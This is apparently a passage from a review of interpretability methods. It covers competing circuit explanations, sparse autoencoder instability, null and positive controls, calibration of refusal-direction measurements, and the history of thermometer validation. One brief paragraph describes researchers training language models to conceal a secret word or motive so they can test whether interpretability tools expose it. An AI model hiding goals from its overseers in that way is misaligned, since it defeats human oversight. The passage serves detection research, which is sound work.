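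Some of the other rival explanations differ only in minor ways. For example, the appendix counts "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" as separate algorithms, although they fit the same neurons and differ only in which value is labeled 1. The totals show that the criteria don't single out one explanation, but they overstate how many importantly different explanations there are.

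When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and under 2% had exactly one alignment. The circuit-first figures are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

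Better or harder training did not eliminate the competing explanations. Teaching a network several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could be combined with any valid circuit in the earlier layers.

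### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with five Pythia models and a copying task, in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict "D". They varied how common the words were and extracted three circuits per frequency band in each model, for a total of 75.

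The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but this does not establish that the models used two mechanisms. Connections found for only one frequency band also helped with the others, and in the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions within one band also gave different circuits that did the same job. The tests could detect a real difference, because they did so in small transformers trained to use separate components for two rules.

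However, rival circuits for the same task can function differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally equivalent. Someone who finds two circuits for one task therefore has to test whether the difference matters.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of smaller groups, each made up of 12 selected neurons. Three models answered questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Replacing a group's activations with those from a question about the main character often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Replacing the full group changed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, replacing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it.

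These subsets need not be two complete mechanisms, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons will overturn it, so the 12 can be split into three separate sets that each do so. If the lead is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4 and in 4 of 13 where it was larger, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. Whether a group of neurons looks unique can therefore depend on the size of the lead.

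### Too many allowed explanations, or too many working mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces non-identifiability to two sources. Underspecification means that the class of allowed explanations is so large that many fit the same data, as with the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$. It mainly affects probes, attribution and SAEs. Overdetermination means that the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation and circuits.

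The usual remedy for underspecification is to restrict the class, for instance by limiting a probe's capacity or preferring small weights. This can make the answer unique without making it true. The preference for small weights selects $(0.5,0.5)$ regardless of what the network reads. Restriction can also discard information. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components agreed well across inputs, but largely because the same MLP blocks appeared in the circuits for every task. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their tasks but varied between inputs.

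Restricting the class does not resolve overdetermination. In the network with two redundant city units, either unit can produce the output, so a circuit with only $u_1$, only $u_2$ or both reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both units, which is the only complete description, and leaves a tie between the other two. Swapping the units leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

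Interventions on single units can distinguish the candidate circuits. If a researcher sets $u_1$ to 0 on a sentence about Paris, the circuit with only $u_1$ predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs 1. Setting $u_2$ to 0 rules out the other small circuit in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. In a large network, knowing which interventions will separate competing explanations is much harder. Interchange interventions are among the richer tests available, yet 159 alignments passed that test in the XOR network.

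One might instead try to get a unique answer by asking about less. Suppose at least one allowed explanation answers every question exactly, and let $Z(Q)$ be the set of explanations that answer all the questions in a list $Q$ correctly. Then

$$Q\subseteq Q' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Z(Q')\subseteq Z(Q),$$

because whatever answers the longer list correctly also answers the shorter one. Dropping questions can only add rivals or leave their number unchanged.

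If no explanation answers every question correctly, dropping a question can break a tie. Suppose explanation A gets only the first of two questions wrong and explanation B gets only the second wrong. If the second question is dropped, B alone scores best, but only because the question it got wrong no longer counts.

### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

The simplest test of identifiability for an SAE is to retrain it with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features in each dictionary were shared between seeds. They saw such disagreement in three language models and several kinds of SAE. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

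The percentage depends on what counts as shared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, pairs the directions in two dictionaries one to one. Its strictest count includes a pair only if the encoder and decoder both produce it, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each. That is far above chance, since in 4,000 dimensions the closest of 131,000 random directions would typically reach only about 0.08. But it is a lenient test of sameness, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 still differ substantially.

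Uniqueness results for sparse codes give some reason to hope for better agreement. Suppose two codes, $z$ and $z'$, each have at most $k$ active features and produce the same activation. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If every set of $2k$ directions in the dictionary $D$ is linearly independent, then $z=z'$, so each activation has only one sparse code. Classical theorems extend this uniqueness to the dictionary itself if the activations are exact sparse sums and the data include enough examples of each combination of features.

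It is unclear whether such theory applies to SAEs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that SAE dictionaries can contain pairs of directions that are nearly parallel or nearly opposite. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs one direction for each sign. Two opposite directions are linearly dependent, which violates the condition for uniqueness even when $k=1$.

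The same paper calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the directions. This is a weaker condition than recovering the network's true features. If runs disagree, they can't all have found those features, but they could also agree on the wrong ones, for example if every run split the weekday circle into seven directions.

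Disagreement between seeds is also less damaging than the 30% figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a run with a different seed. Most of the ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable features. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text.

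In synthetic data, Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs could recover the subspace a feature occupied but divided it into different directions on each run. A plane has no preferred pair of axes, so two runs can describe the same plane with different pairs. A researcher who treats these pairs as equivalent can identify the plane, but cannot claim that a particular direction in it is a unit of the network.

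Part of the disagreement may come from poor fitting rather than from limits in the evidence. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaced the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse code for each activation throughout training. Dictionaries and codes from different seeds then agreed substantially better on the same kind of data, in both vision and language models.

### Choosing by simplicity and other virtues

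Scientists often have several theories that fit the evidence, and they choose among them by other standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose doing the same in interpretability. Their motivating example is that Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) gave apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend a list of "explanatory virtues", properties they consider reliable signs of truth. The most important for choosing between explanations are simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary, which means that small changes to the explanation make it worse.

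Measures of simplicity, the obvious tie-breaker between explanations, can conflict, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. These measures include the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to describe it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Even a plain count depends on what the researcher treats as basic. For example, "at least one of A and B, but not both" is equivalent to "only A or only B", but with AND, OR and NOT gates the first takes four gates and the second takes five. If "this but not that" is a single gate, both take three.

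They also cite earlier work by Ayonrinde in which measuring an SAE's explanation by description length instead of sparsity made the explanation unique. This may be a good way to choose a dictionary's size. But the unique shortest description may not be the one the network uses, because training doesn't guarantee that the network uses the shortest. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether having one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

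Success on new data is a better tie-breaker because it adds evidence. The weights $(1,0)$ and $(3,-2)$ give the same prediction whenever $x_1=x_2$, but on an input where $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, they give 1 and 3.

### Whether the rivals are really different

Another reply is that many rival explanations are the same explanation in different forms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that comparing individual circuits is a mistake and propose comparing families of circuits. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

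To test this without interpreting the networks, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one model's activations into another's. If two models share an interpretation, a model should be closer by this measure to its own variant than to the other model only about half the time. The score is 1 in that case and 0 if the models can always be told apart.

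They first tried this on transformers built to check whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the six algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, the score averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

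Such a test can show that a difference between two circuits is superficial, as Makou and colleagues showed more directly by exchanging connections, but it doesn't determine which algorithm two models share. It also uses a circuit to decide which components may be altered, and the choice of circuit may be arbitrary. Sun and Toneva point out that, as with causal abstraction, the definition becomes empty if any alignment map is allowed.

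### What a realist about mechanisms needs

A pragmatist can accept several explanations as long as they predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions posit different quantities but make the same predictions. The pragmatist still needs the explanations to agree wherever someone will rely on them, and the weights $(1,0)$ and $(3,-2)$ show how badly they can disagree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

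A realist holds that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can find it. Non-identifiability doesn't refute this view, since it limits only what the evidence can establish. But realists need identifiability most. Any of the perfect circuits is enough to predict XOR, but a claim that the network really uses "at least one, but not both" requires evidence against every rival explanation.

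Some of these disputes may arise because the candidate explanations did not include the right one. The activations of the neurons that could be labelled "neither" or "not both" fell as more inputs were 1. A realist could reasonably say that each neuron tracks how many inputs are 1, and that both labels discard part of this information. Méloux and colleagues allowed only two-valued variables, so their search could not have returned that explanation.

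## Controls and calibration: testing whether a method can be trusted

Before comparing rival explanations, a researcher can check whether the method would have produced a similar explanation for a network that lacks the proposed mechanism. A null model is a comparison system without the mechanism, such as the same architecture with random weights, and a trustworthy method should not find the mechanism in it. A positive control is a system known to contain the mechanism, so a working method must find it. Both tests are necessary because a method that reported a sentiment direction in every network would pass every positive control, and one that never reported anything would pass every null test.

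### How often a null does as well

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on a trained network. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on $B$ null models and counts how many of them, $k$, reach at least 80%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the Monte Carlo p-value

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

If the trained network were no different from the nulls, its score would be equally likely to hold any rank among the $B+1$ networks. Its chance of ranking first would be $1/(B+1)$, which is the p-value when no null scores as high. With 20 nulls this is $1/21$, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one null scores at least as high, the p-value is $2/21$, or about 0.095. Without the added 1s, the p-value would be 0 whenever no null scored as high, even though 20 comparisons can't rule out chance.

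The test is valid for any number of nulls, but the smallest possible p-value depends on that number. With 100 nulls it is $1/101$, or about 0.0099. This is too large if 12 layers are tested separately with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The correction lowers a threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 nulls to reach. Using the best layer's score as the result, both for the trained network and for each null, requires fewer nulls because there is only one test.

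A network that beats all 20 nulls gets a p-value of 0.048 whether its margin is narrow or wide, so the p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT, using 100 copies with random weights. They averaged each layer's activations over a sentence from a film review and trained a linear probe to predict from the average whether the review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the probes used only 1,000 sentences, which may be too few to detect a modest improvement, and the trained model's advantage grew in later layers.

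Parts of speech gave a similar result, except that the middle layers outperformed the random copies. With 100 nulls, though, no layer could have passed a correction for testing 12 layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words.

A third experiment used Pythia-160m and place names. Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the model's initial word vectors with an $R^2$ of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When Méloux and colleagues kept those vectors but randomised the layers after them, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. Probes did clearly better on the last layer of the trained model, so its layers had added or at least preserved geographical information. But most of what those probes found was already in the initial word vectors.

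### What each null rules out

The geography experiment kept the trained word vectors because it tested what the later layers add. Randomizing the word vectors too would have tested something different. The table shows what a researcher can conclude when the trained network's result clearly beats each kind of null.

| Null | What it leaves intact | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The text and the architecture | These two are enough to produce the result |
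| Random layers, trained word vectors | Also what the model learned about individual words | The result was already in the word vectors |
| Rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would have done as well |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of examples with each label | The method can fit arbitrary labels this well |
| An early checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Early training is enough to produce the result |

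A null is useful only if it destroys what the claim is about. Rotating the activations, for example, can't test a linear probe. If $Q$ is the rotation, a probe with weights $w$ can be replaced by one with weights $Qw$, and

$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh)=w\cdot h$$

for every activation $h$, so retraining the probe recovers the same accuracy. The rotation is a good null for a claim that individual neurons are meaningful, because it mixes the neurons together.

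Shuffled labels expose a probe that memorises its training examples, much as Hewitt and Liang's random tags do. But the sentiment probes on random copies of BERT would pass this test, because the words in a review predict its label and shuffling breaks that connection.

An early checkpoint is most informative if the model couldn't yet do the task. Suppose a method finds a convincing "multiplication circuit" in a checkpoint that can't multiply. The circuit may be part of the later mechanism, but finding it is no evidence that the model multiplies.

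### Saliency maps and SAEs on random networks

Random weights became well known as a null through saliency maps, which colour an image's pixels by their attribution scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found these maps can still look plausible after the researcher randomises the network's weights. A map that mostly traces the outlines in a photograph will look sensible whatever the network computes.

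Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version was the model before any training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either everywhere or everywhere except in the word vectors. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each occurrence of a token with a new random vector, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

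A language model then described a sample of features from each SAE. In a separate prompt, the language model used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activated the feature, and the description was scored on the accuracy of those judgements. In Pythia-6.9b, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent word vectors scored near chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in smaller models, which is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

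The features themselves were different. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$ in its strongest examples, and from this the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t .$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones, where features often fired on just one or a few tokens. Those features are the easiest to describe, and a description such as "fires on the word *nature*" can be perfect even if the network has computed nothing from the word.

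Random networks can yield such features because they preserve some of the structure in their input. If a word vector is a sparse sum $x=Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z,$$

which is a sum with the same strengths $z$ and different directions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random MLPs might even make their input look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing further from trained models. Their result concerns the scores.

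Other measures better distinguish SAEs trained on a trained model from those trained on an untrained one. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, compares SAEs from layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after the model was trained. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly better on automated descriptions, but far better when individual features had to predict labelled concepts or when removing features had to correct a biased classifier. Part of that advantage comes from the network itself, since ordinary probes on its activations were 94% accurate after training and 84% before. The untrained model's SAEs scored higher on one test of whether features affect only their own concept. *SAEBench* warns against reading much into this, because the test measures changes in probe accuracy, and the untrained model's probes were less accurate to begin with.

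*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a small similarity between the features of original and randomised models, as expected if both include some simple features of the text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of Pythia-70m no better after the model was trained than before, so good reconstruction is not evidence of learned structure in that model.

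### Randomising the SAE instead of the network

A network with random weights differs from a trained one in so many ways that it may be too easy a baseline to beat on some measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained network and randomised part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They reasoned that if a score shows that the SAE has learned the right features, the score should fall when the SAE can't learn them.

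One baseline kept the dictionary's directions random and fixed during training. Another kept the encoder random and fixed, so training could adjust only the SAE's thresholds and dictionary. A milder baseline started from random directions and let each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at least 0.8.

On Gemma-2-2B, this milder baseline nearly matched ordinary SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the SAEs, and its features scored 0.88 for automated descriptions, compared with 0.90. It also did as well as the SAEs on a causal test of whether one fact about a city, such as its country, can be changed without changing others, such as its language.

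Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. But the milder baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02. Training can therefore still turn every direction a long way towards something useful.

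The stricter baselines did worse on most measures. With fixed random directions, the SAE explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the causal test, compared with about 0.73 for ordinary SAEs. These measures therefore respond to learning, although the baseline scores are uncomfortably high. The test in which a single feature has to identify a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, is much less informative. At one setting, an SAE with random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

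Korznikov and colleagues offer these baselines as a test, and an SAE that clearly beat them all would have better evidence behind it. A separate check is to train SAEs repeatedly and see whether the same features reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. But a feature of a random network could also reappear in every run if it fired on a common word, so this check can't replace a null baseline.

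### Networks with a known answer

The simplest positive control uses artificial activations built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems likely in language, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

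These figures show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, and TopK's success in the first test shows that the right ones could be recovered. It is less clear that SAEs miss as many features in real models. Korznikov and colleagues expect real networks to be harder because their features are correlated, but the artificial activations had unusually many active features per dimension. By the earlier estimate $\sqrt{k/d}$, the noise in reading a feature is $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45, in this test, compared with $\sqrt{160/2304}$, or 0.26, for an SAE with 160 active features in Gemma-2-2B.

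A researcher can also plant a whole mechanism in a network, by setting its weights by hand or by training it in a way that forces a particular solution. The small network with two redundant city units is one such control, and the method of ablating one unit at a time fails it. The two-rule transformers on which Makou and colleagues checked their circuit comparison are another.

Board games offer a different kind of known answer, because the rules determine which piece is on which square. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They doubt that this carries over to language, where rare words already make the input sparse in a meaningful way. Knowing the board also doesn't show how the network represents it. If an SAE has no feature for a square, the SAE may have failed or the network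 may not represent that square separately.

Success on a planted mechanism shows only that a method works when its assumptions hold, because the designer usually builds the mechanism to fit those assumptions. An SAE that recovers features from sparse sums has not been tested on features that lie along curves, and a circuit method that succeeds on a network with one pathway may still fail on a network with backup pathways. Failure is often more informative, because if a method can't find an isolated mechanism in a small network, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. The exception is when the artificial case is harder in some respect, as the one with crowded activations may be.

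Researchers have trained real language models to conceal a word or a motive, then tested whether activation oracles and NLAs could reveal it. Planting a secret this way is a compromise. The rest of the network is natural, but a secret added in brief extra training might be easier to isolate than something the model learned gradually along with everything else.

### A positive control that scores like a random direction

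A method that passed its tests elsewhere can still fail at a particular place in a particular model. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures from a research programme on how chat models represent morality and refuse requests. In each case, the measurement returned a believable number instead of an error.

One measurement was meant to show whether the direction for refusing lies among the directions for moral content. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the moral directions span a three-dimensional subspace. If $P$ projects onto this subspace and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the score is

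$$s=\|Pv\|,$$

which is 1 if $v$ lies inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. A low score for the refusal direction would suggest that refusing has little to do with moral content.

As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson scored moral directions that had been left out when building the subspace. They should have scored high, but at the token just before the model's reply they scored only 0.40 to 0.47. The null was a set of random directions that varied in the same way as the activations. The 95th percentile of their scores was 0.557, so directions known to be moral didn't stand out from random ones. A low score for the refusal direction at this token would therefore have been uninformative.

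The reason is that activations at this token vary in few directions. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variances along the main axes of the activations. Their participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

estimates the effective number of dimensions. It is 10 if ten axes have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if a single axis dominates. At this token it was 14.7, compared with more than 40 at tokens in the request itself. A random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions typically has a score of about $\sqrt{3/d}$ for a three-dimensional subspace. For 4,000 dimensions this is 0.03, but for 14.7 it is 0.45, right in the range of the positive control.

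The positive control falls below the null's 95th percentile, which Reblitz-Richardson describes as falling below the null. By the $\sqrt{3/d}$ estimate, the control is roughly level with a typical random direction, which is enough to make the test useless. Measuring at another token would fix this, as would asking a question that can be answered at the original token, such as whether the directions for refusing and for judging a request are similar.

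A low participation ratio is only a warning sign. GPT-OSS-20B also had a low ratio at the corresponding token, but its moral directions still scored above the null (0.53 versus 0.48). Reblitz-Richardson would have discarded a usable measurement by relying on the ratio alone.

### An attribution that adds up to three times the total

Another failure occurred when Reblitz-Richardson estimated how much each part of OLMo-3 contributes to the refusal direction. Since the residual stream is a running sum, the contributions of the word vectors, attention heads and MLPs should add up to the total. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson divided the sum of the estimated contributions by the actual total. The result should have been 1 but was 3.05. The analysis still passed because the check only required a value of at least 0.90.

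The mistake lay in the rescaling step that simplified equations for a transformer leave out. Many models rescale the residual stream before a block reads it, but OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the stream:

$$h'=h+\mathrm{norm}\Big(\sum_j o_j\Big), \qquad \mathrm{norm}(x)=\frac{\gamma}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\odot x .$$

Here $o_j$ is the output of attention head $j$, $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the typical size of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ is a list of learned multipliers, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attribution used the outputs $o_j$ without the rescaling. For example, if two heads produce 6 and 3 along the refusal direction and the model then divides the block's output by 3, the heads add 2 and 1. The uncorrected contributions sum to 9, but the actual total is 3.

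For a given token, the rescaling multiplies every head's output in a block by the same factors, so a researcher can apply those factors to each head separately. This correction changed the ratio from 3.05 to 0.9999. It also changed the relative importance of the parts, because the factors differ between blocks. The share attributed to MLPs rose from 0.23 to 0.384, whereas dividing everything by 3.05 would have left it at 0.23.

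The new check requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10. It would catch this mistake in other models that rescale their blocks' outputs, but it would miss errors that cancel, such as crediting one head with too much and another with too little.

### A four-step protocol

Reblitz-Richardson derives a protocol from these failures. Its first step is to calibrate the measurement by comparing the result with a matched null and a positive control at the same place in the same model.

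A second way to check a confusing result is to measure another outcome that the same intervention should change. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the content of a request raised refusals for some requests and lowered them for others. The same replacement changed the model's moral judgements consistently, which is evidence that the intervention itself worked. The refusal results were erratic because the model already refused 83–100% of the original requests, which left little room for an increase.

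The third step, before running a large experiment, is to calculate the smallest effect it could detect. For the Llama refusals, earlier data showed that no feasible number of examples would settle the question. In that case, the researcher has to change the measurement rather than collect more data.

Finally, researchers who claim that a model uses something to decide should report whether they intervened before or after the decision. Llama had already made its decision by layer 16, where its refusals seemed much more responsive to adding harmful content than to removing it, with an asymmetry of 0.82 compared with −0.20 for OLMo. At layer 12, where both models' decisions could still change, the asymmetry was −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo, so the gap between the models shrank from 1.03 to 0.26.

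All this evidence comes from one research programme and four models, and Reblitz-Richardson observed each failure in only one or two of them. The list contains only the failures that someone caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many the protocol misses. One error was caught only after publication. Late layers had been reported as 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but the ratio fell to about 2 after a correction for the size of the activations. A fresh rereading of the results exposed the error, and the paper doesn't claim that the protocol would have caught it before publication.

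### What passing the tests can establish

Beating a null rules out one specified alternative, and passing a positive control shows that a method can detect one kind of mechanism under one set of conditions. Neither result shows which explanation is correct. For example, the rival explanations of a trained XOR network could all fit it better than they fit a random network and still contradict each other.

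Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose three standards that a method should meet before anyone uses it to evaluate a model. Its claims should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove them wrong. They should be reproducible, so that the same mechanism turns up across runs and under small changes. And they should be predictive, which means stating in advance how the model will behave under new conditions. The paper rates four families of methods:

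| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights as explanations | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models are networks that must make their predictions from concepts labelled by people, so an expert can change a concept and see whether the prediction changes. No family of methods meets all three standards.

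The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and some are oversimplified. The "no" for SAEs fits the disagreement between training runs, but many individual features reappear reliably across runs. The "yes" for probes is correct but only limited reassurance, because a probe can find sentiment just as reproducibly in a BERT with random weights.

Nulls and positive controls test prediction less than they test the other standards. Lee, Liu and colleagues show why prediction matters with the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose one neuron controls this choice, and in the available data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "Doctor" and "male" then describe the neuron equally well. Both descriptions would outperform controls with random weights or shuffled labels, and both would hold up in repeated runs, but only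 "doctor" implies that the model infers gender from the profession. To tell them apart, the researcher has to give the model sentences about female doctors and male nurses.

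## How other sciences validate their measurements

Researchers can test a method against a known answer when they plant a mechanism in a network, but nobody knows the right answer for the features and circuits that a language model develops by itself. Other sciences have validated instruments without a known answer to check them against. Physicists came to trust thermometers before they had an independent way to find the true temperature, and psychologists and neuroscientists still study mental states that nobody can observe directly.

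### A thermometer to test a thermometer

A mercury thermometer measures temperature by the expansion of mercury. If $X$ is the temperature and $Y$ the height of the column, anyone marking a scale on the glass has to assume some function $X=f(Y)$, and anyone spacing the marks evenly assumes that $f$ is linear. To test this, a physicist would compare the thermometer's readings with the true temperature at several points, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate. Hasok Chang, in his history *Inventing Temperature* (2004), calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws").

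The circle mattered in practice because liquids disagree. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives these readings for three thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At least two of these liquids expand unevenly, but the readings don't show which.

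Even the boiling point of water took work to establish as a fixed point. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Physicists eventually got a more reliable fixed point by specifying the pressure and the vessel, and by putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

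De Luc also tried to avoid the circularity by mixing hot and cold water. If equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C settle at 50°C, a good thermometer should read 50 in the mixture, and other proportions test other points. On a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 in a mixture that De Luc calculated to be at 40. An alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and a water thermometer read 19.2, so mercury seemed clearly the most accurate.

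But the calculation assumes that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. Write $c(t)$ for the heat needed to warm the water by one degree at temperature $t$. The mixture settles at the temperature $T$ where the cold half has gained as much heat as the hot half has lost:

$$\int_0^T c(t)\,dt=\int_T^{100} c(t)\,dt .$$

If $c$ is constant, $T$ is 50. If $c$ rose steadily by 20% between 0°C and 100°C, $T$ would be 52.3, and De Luc would have rejected a perfect thermometer for reading 2.3 degrees too high. Measuring how $c$ varies with temperature requires a thermometer, so the test is still circular. Later theorists of heat disagreed about the direction of the error, with John Dalton arguing that mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated and René-Just Haüy arguing that they were cooler.

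### Regnault's comparability test

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault set a weaker requirement, that two thermometers of the same type give the same reading in the same conditions. Any type that gives the true temperature must meet this requirement. Regnault could test this "comparability" without knowing the true temperature, by building thermometers of the same type that differed only in some detail that shouldn't matter.

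Regnault found that mercury thermometers made with different types of glass disagreed with each other. Where an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in ordinary glass read 354.0°C and mercury in a type of crystal glass read 360.5°C. Air thermometers agreed much more closely. When Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, their readings never differed by more than 0.29°C in tests up to about 340°C.

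De Luc's test needed a theory of how water absorbs heat, while Regnault's needed little more than the assumption that a body has only one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value.

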